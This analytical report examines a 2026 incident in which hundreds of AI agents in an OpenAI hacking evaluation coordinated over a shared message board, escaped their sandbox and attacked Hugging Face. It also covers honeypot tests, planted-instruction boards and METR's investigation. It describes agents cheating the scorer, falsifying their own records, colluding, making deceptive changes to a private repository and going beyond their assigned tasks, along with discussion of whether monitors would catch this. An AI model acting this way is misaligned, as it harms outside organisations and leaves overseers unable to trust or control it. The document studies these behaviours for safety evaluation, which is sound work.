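A honeypot is a tempting target planted to see who will attack it. A table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), lists results for an "ExploitGym honeypot" of 48.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0 per cent for Astra. OpenAI's safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), explains how the test works.

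OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag outside the assigned target, in what looks like the test's own infrastructure. One hiding place is an internal package registry with a deliberate weakness. Reaching the hidden flag takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident.

The registry in this test resembles the service that the July agents shared, but the system card describes no other agents using it and no messages to read. The test measures whether a model working alone will attack a system outside its assignment, so it cannot show how a shared channel affects that behavior.

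The system card confirms the zero for Astra but gives different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of cases. In a slightly updated version of the test, which OpenAI added on 22 September, it tried in 59.6 per cent of cases and succeeded in 53.0 per cent. The announcement's 48.2 per cent may count only successful attacks in the original version, since it is 7.2 points below 55.4 and the later version shows a similar gap of 6.6 points between attempts and successes. This is a guess, and a single figure is ambiguous unless it is quoted with the version it comes from.

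The July records could not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol would attack an outside system without other agents to follow. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but agents running the internal research model had done most of the work of starting it. The honeypot test helps answer the question, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an unassigned system about half the time with no other agents present. OpenAI found that it still speculated about other agents, including the possibility of contacting them, in 43 per cent of a representative sample of its runs, compared with under 4 per cent for Astra.

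In a note added on 9 September, OpenAI said that it had developed the test after the Hugging Face incident and had not built honeypot training environments to target the test or reproduce the incident. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and OpenAI presents the honeypot as a check on whether Astra also avoids them in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI states that it built two other alignment tests described in the same document after Astra had finished training, but it does not say this about the honeypot, so that test may have existed while Astra was still in training.

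How much a result of zero shows also depends on the number of runs. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2 per cent of honeypot cases, which implies at least about 400 runs. If none of 400 independent runs contained an attack, the true rate is probably below about 0.75 per cent for tasks like these. OpenAI also repeated the test with simulated time budgets of 30 minutes, four hours and a year, and found no real attacks, though one run had been flagged by mistake.

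Astra never touched OpenAI's honeypot, but it did attack out-of-scope targets in tests with a different setting and wording. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings OpenAI includes in the system card, placed Astra in simulations of difficult cyber tests where internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Other language models simulated every system in the test, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation.

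### A board with planted instructions

OpenAI's system card also describes a test that does involve a message channel. An agent has to complete a browsing task without internet access. It can use a simulated message board, which OpenAI has filled with messages urging it to, for example, reveal private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to make bad behaviour more likely, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would behave badly in ordinary use.

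The table compares the results with those from the updated honeypot test. The board figures cover only the runs in which the agent found the board.

| Model | Attacked the honeypot | Tried to communicate on the board | Did the unauthorised thing it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 27% | 0% |

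GPT-6 Sol's results are the most informative in the table. It never attacked the honeypot, but it followed improper instructions from supposed peers in about one run in nine, which a developer who relied on the honeypot alone would have missed. Astra used the board about as often as GPT-6 Sol but never followed the instructions posted there, which fits AE Studio's finding that joining a channel and following instructions on it are separate behaviours.

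Again, no live agent wrote or answered the messages. OpenAI doesn't report testing the same instructions from a source other than an agent, such as an ordinary web page, so we can't tell whether it mattered that they seemed to come from peers. OpenAI also says its measurements exclude communication between agents working for the same user in Codex, which its staff had noticed in internal testing.

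### What nobody has reproduced

Together, these experiments have reproduced much of what individual agents did in July. When given impossible tasks, publicly available models will probe a package service, occasionally ask other agents for help, post exploits, use exploits they find and attack systems outside their assignment. Some will also act on improper requests from supposed peers. How often they do so depends heavily on the model. None of these experiments included the internal research model.

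The nearest deliberate experiment on group behaviour involved maths rather than hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his AI newsletter, describes how Google DeepMind set 100 live agents to work on 71 open maths problems. The agents could message one another, and a shared library showed them every successful submission. One agent found a way to exploit the system that evaluated their work, and the exploit spread through the library and later through messages. Without outside intervention, some agents that had been reluctant adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected to the cheating.

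In that case, a cheat spread among live agents without any planted messages. But DeepMind had given the agents their channels and meant them to collaborate, and the exploit was not an attack on an outside company. There was also only one connected group, so we can't estimate how often such a cheat would spread.

Anthropic has run 45 live agents with a shared forum, but it asked them to look for software flaws and review one another's findings.

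None of these experiments has had hundreds of live agents with separate tasks start a channel, keep it going for days, divide up an attack and give up their own chances for one another. They also haven't compared how often live agents attack with and without a channel, or reproduced the rush to join once the first weakness was confirmed. An experimenter could test part of that rush at little expense by planting messages that appear to come from five attackers in some runs and 500 in others, and checking whether the test agent becomes more likely to join.

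## Do more agents make a stronger attack?

Adding agents can strengthen an attack in three ways. More agents make more attempts, they can share discoveries quickly, and together they may do work that none of them could do alone. The extra attempts don't require the agents to communicate, but the other two gains need a channel between agents, such as a shared service.

### More attempts

Suppose each of n agents has the same chance p of succeeding, and one agent's result tells us nothing about another's. The chance of at least one success is

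1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, a single agent has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding a weakness. With 700 isolated agents, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.998⁷⁰⁰, or about 75 per cent, although on average only 1.4 of them succeed. The chance is about 13 per cent with 70 agents and about 94 per cent with 1,400, so the second 700 agents add much less than the first.

The attacker could also run one agent for much longer. If agents find weaknesses at a steady rate and one agent needs 1,000 hours on average, 100 agents need ten hours. The larger group finishes sooner but uses the same total agent time. Real agents don't work at a steady rate, however. Many short runs may suit Claude Opus 4.6, which soon stalled on ExploitGym, while a long run lets a more persistent model, such as Claude Mythos Preview, build on what it has already learned.

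The formula also assumes the attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model because they tend to have the same ideas. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

Adding agents can help much less when they share the same habits. Suppose the model can find the right approach on only half of the systems it attacks. Each agent has a 0.4 per cent chance of success on those systems and no chance on the rest. The average success rate is still 0.2 per cent, and the expected number of successes among 700 agents is still 1.4. But the chance of at least one success falls from 75 to about 47 per cent, and extra copies of the model cannot raise it above 50 per cent. Adding a different model might, if it can find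 the right approach on systems where the first cannot. In July, about 95 per cent of the attackers ran the same model.

OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and that a second agent independently gained the same access later that night. We would expect repeated discoveries like this when many agents attempt something hard but possible. We can't use them to estimate p, though, because OpenAI does not say how many agents tried and failed.

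### Passing on a discovery

Sharing increases the number of agents that can use the invented weakness, but the chance that at least one agent finds it stays at 75 per cent. If the agents are isolated, an average of 1.4 of them find it. If the first agent to find it posts it where all the others can read it, all 700 can use it.

The gain is larger when an attack takes several steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an agent that reaches a step has a 5 per cent chance of solving it. An isolated agent completes all three about once in 8,000 attempts, so the chance that any of 700 isolated agents finishes is only about 8 per cent. Now suppose that agents post their solutions, and everyone moves on to the next step once one agent has solved the current one. About 35 of the 700 agents will be able to solve each step, so the group is almost certain to finish, even though the agents are no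 more skilled than before, because no single agent has to solve all three steps.

These numbers are also invented, and they favour the group. They are based on the assumptions that every agent has enough budget left to try the next step and can use what the others post, and that an agent which solves one step is no more likely than the rest to solve another. If some agents are consistently better, because of their instructions or an early insight, isolated agents will finish more often than calculated.

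In parts of the July attack, runs did build on each other's work. OpenAI reports that one run took a Hugging Face production credential from the message board, used it to get credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage, and posted on the board that the new credentials were valid.

But a single agent, 38148c, had found both the first credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's systems. METR thinks another agent had assigned it the search for credentials, so it was not working alone, but neither discovery required hundreds of attackers.

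Most of the attackers joined once the attack was already succeeding, so their number, 700, is partly a result of the attack's strength and not simply its cause. Something similar could happen in any test where agents choose whether to join, because successful attacks would attract more of them. To measure the effect of group size, an experimenter has to set the size in advance.

### Work that needs more than one agent

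METR's argument that the group could do what a lone agent could not rests on a list of milestones, nearly all of them in the agents' efforts to cheat the test. The break-in at Hugging Face is not on the list. According to METR, the agents:

- built altered versions of many targets that could be beaten with the assigned bug, and placed them in the package service's store;
- extracted information about the scorer from runs that had already ended;
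- developed tools for falsifying records of their own actions;
- maintained shared tools for internet access, set up automatic monitoring of container resets and gained administrator access to the package service.

The information about the scorer is the strongest example. A run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so an agent working alone could not learn how the scorer handled that answer and then use the knowledge, however large its budget. METR counted 351 messages from the devices that agents left behind for this purpose, though some early ones were false alarms. This work needed at least two agents but not hundreds, except perhaps to supply enough volunteers.

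It is less clear that the other milestones needed more than one agent. Building an easier version of one program is ordinary software work, and the group may have done it for many targets simply because it had many agents. The agents never got the test to use the altered versions. Agents already had internet access before the main board existed.

METR made no comparison run with isolated agents that could show whether working as a group made the attack stronger. The group failed to find a general cheat, but METR does not know whether it would have succeeded if so many runs had not ended abruptly on 12 July, so the failure does not show that coordination achieved little.

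Agents in a group may fail to combine what they know. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that discussed a decision and then voted. All four agents had the facts that pointed to the wrong option, but the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. An attack can also depend on agents sharing what they know, for example when one has a password and another knows which system it opens. If one agent can hold all the information, dividing it among several may weaken the attack.

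### How extra agents get in the way

Agents that share something scarce can use it up. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access as often as 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. OpenAI's agents similarly overloaded the package service on 4 July and lost their first message board as a result.

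Larger groups also had more trouble combining their work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours and measured how many of their proposed changes ended up in the shared code. This share fell for all the models as the groups grew, most steeply for two older ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. A group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes and completed few of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both shared a good deal of code and got most of their changes accepted.

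More agents also give defenders more to notice. If each agent has a 0.2 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, the same formula gives 700 agents a 75 per cent chance of setting off at least one. An attack that depends on staying hidden may therefore work better with a few agents than with hundreds.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a company blog's summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction. But Hugging Face did not connect the warnings or treat them as urgent enough while the attack was under way. When it did act, the agents' shared access became a weakness, because the credentials it cancelled stopped working for every agent that relied on them.

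### Measuring the size of an attack

One can measure the size of an attack by the number of agents, actions or systems involved, by its duration, or by its cost. Some of these measures can rise while others fall, as the July figures show.

| Measure | July 2026 | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 700 | Some may have helped only briefly |
| Actions | About 17,600 recovered | Failed attempts count the same as successful ones |
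| Systems | Code run on 41 production servers | One machine may give access to much more than the others |
| Elapsed time | About four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face | How many agents were working at once |
| Cost | Budgets redacted | How much went on failed or unrelated work |

The number of agents may be visible only to whoever runs them. Hugging Face first attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and still referred to "the agent" in its later reconstruction. The company could recover commands and match them to its own logs, but the count of about 700 agents came from METR, which had OpenAI's transcripts. A defender who sees one credential used 50 times can't easily tell how many agents used it.

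The number of systems depends on what counts as reaching one. OpenAI's figure covers only servers where agents ran code, whereas the noze summary mentions 181 devices that the agents reached through the company's internal network, which is probably a looser use of "reached". Either count can also miss what mattered most. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys. The agents still read one stored secret, which contained 136 keys.

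Elapsed time measures how long a defender had to respond, while total agent time is a closer measure of what the attacker paid for. If 100 agents attack for ten hours, the attacker uses 1,000 hours of agent time. Readers cannot calculate total agent time for July from the published record, because the agents joined and left at different times and METR's report omits the sizes of their budgets at OpenAI's request.

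For the same reason, outsiders can't work out what the attack cost. The figure of about $400,000 in METR's report is the value of the computing credits METR used to analyse the incident. Anyone estimating the attack's cost would also have to decide whether to include the days that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had spent on other projects, since some of what they learned there helped them later.

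None of these measures shows how much damage an attack did. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An attack with far fewer agents and actions could have done much more harm without that setting.

### How Hugging Face counted the actions

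Hugging Face based its count on logs from the outside program that the agents used as a base for the attack. It retrieved some of these logs while it was shutting the intruders out. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it then matched the log entries to commands and to answers submitted for the evaluation, and compared them with records from its own servers. The agents had split up and encrypted much of their material, so Hugging Face used AI models it could run itself to decode most of it. The company counted about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

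The noze summary gives the total for each day.

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

These add up to 17,613. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took one recorded action about every 11 seconds. A large fraction of the agents had stopped running by 01:30 on 12 July, but that day's total was still half that of 11 July and slightly higher than that of 9 July. The number of actions was therefore a poor measure of how many agents were still running.

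Fortune reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the actions in the total failed, but together they gradually opened a way forward. This is what one would expect if the agents made many low-effort attempts and a few succeeded. A defender who judged the danger by the failure rate would underestimate it, because a few successes were enough.

They also aren't all actions against Hugging Face. About 28 per cent took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had broken into the company's production systems. The noze summary describes the work on 9 July as escaping from OpenAI's sandbox and building a way to send commands, and the work on 10 July as reconnaissance.

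The count of 17,600 actions leaves out much of what the agents did. Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs from one outside base, so actions that took another route may be missing. For example, OpenAI describes one run that obtained Hugging Face data through a chain of unrelated public web services. The logs also would not normally include work inside OpenAI's own systems, such as reading the message board, writing code or deciding what to try next. Dividing the count by 700 agents gives about 25 actions each, which can't be a fair measure of their work. Most of the transcripts that METR examined were very long, often many millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

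The count is best understood as a minimum for the campaign, since it includes only what the company could recover. It therefore does not necessarily contradict Hugging Face's earlier figure of "tens of thousands" of automated actions, reported in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The 80,000 pieces of attack code that outside researchers later decoded are not comparable with either figure, because a piece of code is not the same as an action.

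### Planned comparisons of teams and single agents

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by planning the comparison in advance. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), by researchers at the University of Illinois, is an early and well-known attempt. It tested a team of agents in which a planner explored a website and specialists each looked for one kind of flaw. On about 15 real flaws that nobody had described to the agents, the team succeeded up to about four times as often as a single agent. But the team could launch several specialists in one attempt, and the specialists had documents about their kind of flaw, so the experiment didn't show how much of the gain came from having more agents. The models it used are also long out of date.

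Anthropic published a much larger comparison in August 2026. It gave 45 agents their own virtual machines, a shared forum and the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents in parallel, each assigned to a different part of the code.

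With Claude Mythos Preview, the connected agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21, but the connected agents used 27 million tokens and the independent ones used 6.5 million. The connected agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with 6.5 million tokens they would have found about 64, still three times as many as the independent agents.

Anthropic had also told the independent agents to concentrate on each project's core code, while the connected agents could look anywhere and found roughly half of their flaws outside it. If only flaws in the core code are counted, the connected agents would have found about 32 on the smaller budget, compared with 21 for the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure. Much of the connected agents' apparent advantage therefore came from a larger budget and the freedom to choose where to look,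 which a designer could also give to independent agents.

The connected group found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, more than half, so the independent agents added only nine to the connected group's 266. Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, but this overlap is hard to interpret when one group had four times the other's budget.

The connected agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this specialisation will eventually outperform uncoordinated searching. That is plausible, but its experiment does not yet show it. Searching for flaws is also easier to divide among agents than attacking a live target, because an agent that misses a flaw does not disrupt the others.

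Budgets matter so much because teams use more tokens than single agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that groups of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they repeat background information, send messages and write summaries for one another. The figure is not specific to hacking, but it gives an idea of how much more a team has to achieve to justify the extra tokens.

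Suppose a single agent succeeds in 20 per cent of its runs and a team uses five times as many tokens per run. For the price of one team run, an attacker could make five independent single-agent attempts, with a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A team that succeeds in half its runs would therefore be a worse way to spend the money, even though its success rate per run is much higher than the single agent's. If the team used only three times as many tokens, the attacker could make only three single-agent attempts for the same price, with a 49 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and the team would be slightly better.

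The choice of model can matter more than the number of agents or how they are organised. In Anthropic's connected search, the agents found 266 flaws when they ran on Claude Mythos Preview and 41 when they ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

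## How reliable are the records of a large agent group?

Outsiders know how the July agents worked together mainly because three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the records. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who took part under a contract with METR. By the end they had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than three people could read in six days.

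### Three visits

The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. METR started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 board entries. It asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full board, which arrived late on the last day.

During its second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the team tested how much of the attack these transcripts covered. Of 100 messages picked at random, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to agents in its transcripts. OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search, then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack. It estimated that METR's transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

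OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That is a reasonable way to find the most serious runs, but it leaves out many ordinary participants. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the board's address.

The larger set changed the account of what happened as well as the numbers. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their records, and that "PHASEONE" was part of an agent's name and not a stage in a group project. On 3 August, METR had offered to publish sooner with the gaps clearly stated, and OpenAI had at first chosen that option.

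### Finding the messages

OpenAI's copy of the relevant part of the package service contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", which the agents usually used to mark a message. METR examined the rest only with the help of an OpenAI researcher, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. But in a random sample of these other entries, over 90 per cent seemed to come from agents cheating on cyber tasks, so the message counts leave out most of the traces of misbehaviour in the service.

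About 87 per cent of the "zz" entries were pieces of files. After METR grouped these pieces, it had over 70,000 messages and files, plus about 82,000 entries that matched none of its rules and are probably mostly stray file pieces.

OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for the service by 13 July and administrator rights on the cluster of machines running it by 19 July, so they could have deleted or changed messages before the copy was made. METR found agents that had tried this but none that had succeeded. It thinks major alterations are unlikely, although it had no transcripts from 19 July.

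### Estimating when things happened

Entries on the board had timestamps, but each transcript gave only approximate start and end times. To date the steps in a transcript, METR looked for moments when the agent had seen the real time, for example after asking its computer for the date, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw that it was 10:00, took 40 steps and then saw that it was 10:20, this method would date the tenth step to 10:05, even if the agent had spent the first 15 minutes waiting for a single command.

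To test the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. But known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covers stretches where estimating is easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of ten actions that METR had dated by this method, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes.

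Errors of that size hardly affect a graph of hourly activity. They matter more for claims about which agent copied which, or whether an agent could have read a veto before acting, since agents sometimes gave one another less than a minute to object.

### Tracing 100 messages

METR repeated its coverage test with the larger set of transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. An AI analyst then searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each message and the exact action that posted it, and tried other approaches if the first search failed.

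The analyst found both the agent and the action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither. (METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so METR probably counted one message twice.) Some of the missing actions happened up to three and a half hours after the transcript ended. Two of the missing actions belonged to an agent that had lost its recent record in a container reset.

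METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts capture only a bit over 90 per cent of it. These estimates fit the sample, but with a sample of only 100, the true value of the first could plausibly be as low as about 94.5 per cent, and that of the second anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent.

A separate calculation suggests that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. It first gave 7.5 per cent, which METR thought was too high. OpenAI redacted METR's reasons, so readers cannot check the correction.

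The test measures how completely the records cover the main board, and they could cover the attack less completely. Agents also passed information through other parts of the package service and through outside websites. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication within the service. METR's understanding is consistent with that estimate, but METR did not check it carefully. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without visiting the main board could be missing from the records.

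### AI analysts that resembled their subjects

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. To look for a behaviour, METR had the model go through every transcript in sections, list the entries that showed it and rate their importance from one to five. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a sample of the others, and wrote a report. METR ran 12 of these sweeps over the full dataset. The analyst agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR did not have time to read much of the output from some sweeps, including the one on how agents organised teams.

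Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". He writes that there was too much data to analyze without relying heavily on AI, and that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying.

The analysts made mistakes that people did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure for an early draft. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and expects there are others it has not caught.

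The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described the change as harmless. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

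Deliberate deception by the analysts would be harder to detect than this kind of bias. METR noticed no lies from GPT-5.6 Sol, but is not confident it would have caught any. In July, the same model had cooperated with other agents on work it knew was forbidden, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to cover for them. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage in this investigation, but that he expects this to change with future models.

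These weaknesses affect findings that a behaviour was rare more than findings that it occurred. If an analyst points to a passage in which an agent plans an attack, a person can confirm it by reading the passage. But METR's analysts also reported that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, and to confirm that, a person would have to read everything the analysts passed over. METR does not report how often its sweeps missed a behaviour that was present. Its account of its methods mentions only OpenAI models as analysts, and repeating the sweeps with another company's model would have reduced the risk that a shared bias had shaped the results.

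About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified tool results. Those METR found were all small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied all the data. METR could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. The two organisations agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

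METR left out three topics from its earlier post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. METR also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone. But METR states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This gives readers some protection, because METR could have used the statement to signal a serious disagreement.

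Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how, after publication, commentators asked why the investigators had only six days on site and why OpenAI had limited them to the attack on Hugging Face. Some critics argue that an investigation is not independent if the company concerned chooses the dates, supplies the evidence and can remove material from the report. They add that the investigators depend on the company's goodwill for access to the next incident. They would prefer something closer to a transport accident inquiry, with control over its own report and access that does not require the company's consent.

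METR acknowledges in its report that the team knew its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. But METR stands by its conclusions. It took no payment, although it accepted free computing credits, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. It also says that OpenAI answered questions openly, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and set an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations.

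The critics' objection applies most strongly to what the investigation left out. METR tested whether the data was complete, which led OpenAI to supply a much better dataset. Hugging Face's own logs also confirm that the attack took place. But METR did not examine the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and even an accurate account of one week does not show how unusual that week was.

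Agreement between METR and OpenAI is also weaker confirmation than it may seem. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, METR's work informed OpenAI's analysis, and both relied on OpenAI's records. OpenAI says it also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

### Counts, classifications and anecdotes

METR's findings rely on three kinds of evidence. The first is direct counts, which anyone with the data could repeat by applying the same search or rule. The second depends on an AI model's judgement about what an agent was doing. The third is individual stories, most of which the AI analysts picked out.

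| Finding | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 429 signed messages | Direct count, with a mathematical check of each signature | Misses unusual formats |
| About 1,200 agents on the board | Direct count, apparently from a text search | The search also matches agents that only read the board |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | Direct count using text rules | About 82,000 entries fitted no rule |
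| About 700 attackers | AI classification | Includes supporting work, such as looking for exposed credentials |
| About 60% of board traffic concerned Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July | AI classification | The data probably include messages that agents tried and failed to post |
| Most joining agents wanted to understand the scorer | AI classification of 100 agents | METR did not check the labels in detail |
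| Agents risked their own tasks for others | Selected anecdotes | Shows that it happened, but not how often |

A direct count can still be misleading if the counting rule is poor. For example, METR counted 351 automatic reports on the scorer using a rule that could not distinguish reports set off by the scorer from those set off by the agent itself. METR expects most of them to be false positives. It has better evidence for the few cases it traced individually, including the one that revealed part of the scorer's command.

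The results of AI classifications can depend heavily on the definition used. In one sweep, at least 20 per cent of agents showed a clear interest in altering their own records. Earlier estimates of around 50 per cent used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. Both figures may be correct, but they are hard to interpret without their definitions. The figure of 700 attackers is also hard to interpret, because it counts an agent that briefly searched for credentials the same as one that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

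The anecdotes show most clearly how the agents reasoned, but they are the hardest evidence to generalise from. The analysts looked for striking examples, and METR worries that these may make the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Some details are also uncertain. METR used two separate fragments to reconstruct the message urging KAM1196A to risk its own task. It did this after leaving OpenAI's offices and is not confident that the wording is fully accurate.

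## Do the results carry over to other models and real attacks?

About 1,200 agents used the July message board, and about 700 of them, or 58 per cent, joined the attack on Hugging Face. This share is not an estimate of how often agents would attack in another test, because the agents read the same messages and borrowed the same exploits, and most of them ran on the same model.

### Why 1,200 agents count as about 20

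The earlier formula for the effective number of observations divides the number of agents by what statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the group size and r is the correlation between members. With m = 1,200 and r = 0.05, the design effect is about 61, so the 1,200 agents provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.05 is weak. If half of all agents attack on average, learning that one member of a group attacked raises the chance that another did from 50 to only 52.5 per cent. But this dependence applies to every pair of agents in the group, and 1,200 agents form more than 700,000 pairs. However large the group, its effective sample size cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 20 here.

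The figure of 58 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way with 1,200 independent agents, but about 22 points with 20.

The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. Estimating r requires measuring how much groups differ from one another, and July provides a single connected group. Its 58 per cent is consistent with nearly every such group being close to 58 per cent, but also with most groups never attacking anyone and a few attacking almost unanimously. The real correlation was probably well above 0.05, since participation among the board's established users climbed from about 20 to over 90 per cent after one agent's discovery.

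The attack on Hugging Face happened once, but agents found ways to communicate with one another several times. They set up a message board before OpenAI rebuilt the package service and at least two more afterwards, and METR found them using several other features of the service to communicate. These occasions support the finding that the agents look for ways to talk to one another, although they are related because OpenAI trained the internal research model while an earlier board existed.

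Rerunning the July group ten times would show how much groups differ, but every group would still consist mostly of one model. A claim about AI models in general needs a sample of models. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents collude, provides some evidence from multiple models. Most of them tended to collude when the experimenters gave them a secret channel, but they often wrote plans to collude and then did not follow them.

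### What was particular to July 2026

Several conditions came together in OpenAI's test:

- About 95 per cent of the attackers ran one unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate.
- OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers.
- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.
- Some agents had budgets far larger than OpenAI's products allow and could run for days.

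A customer of OpenAI would normally have a different model, working filters and a smaller budget, but impossible tasks are common in ordinary use. The agents that left the first notes in the package service in May needed files they could not open, which often happens in office work. Their assignments did not involve hacking.

Nobody has tested which of these four conditions the attack needed. If it needed all of them, a similar attack would be very unlikely in everyday use. But three of them tend to occur together in capability tests, because a developer that wants to measure a model's maximum hacking ability will turn off the filters, set hard tasks and allow a large budget. Something similar is therefore most likely to happen in other evaluators' tests.

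### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards around its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It bases this on three tests of its own.

In one, its filters classed agents' work on ExploitGym as high-risk. Writing an exploit is the assigned task, so a filter that flags all such work will flag an obedient agent as readily as one that is attacking Hugging Face. Such a filter would probably have prevented the attack, but only by blocking the whole evaluation. Wang and colleagues' runs with the default filters on independently support this conclusion.

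The second is the propensity test described earlier, in which a product's harness and instructions sharply reduced attacks on outside systems. OpenAI's report attributes this result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another, and does not give the number of runs.

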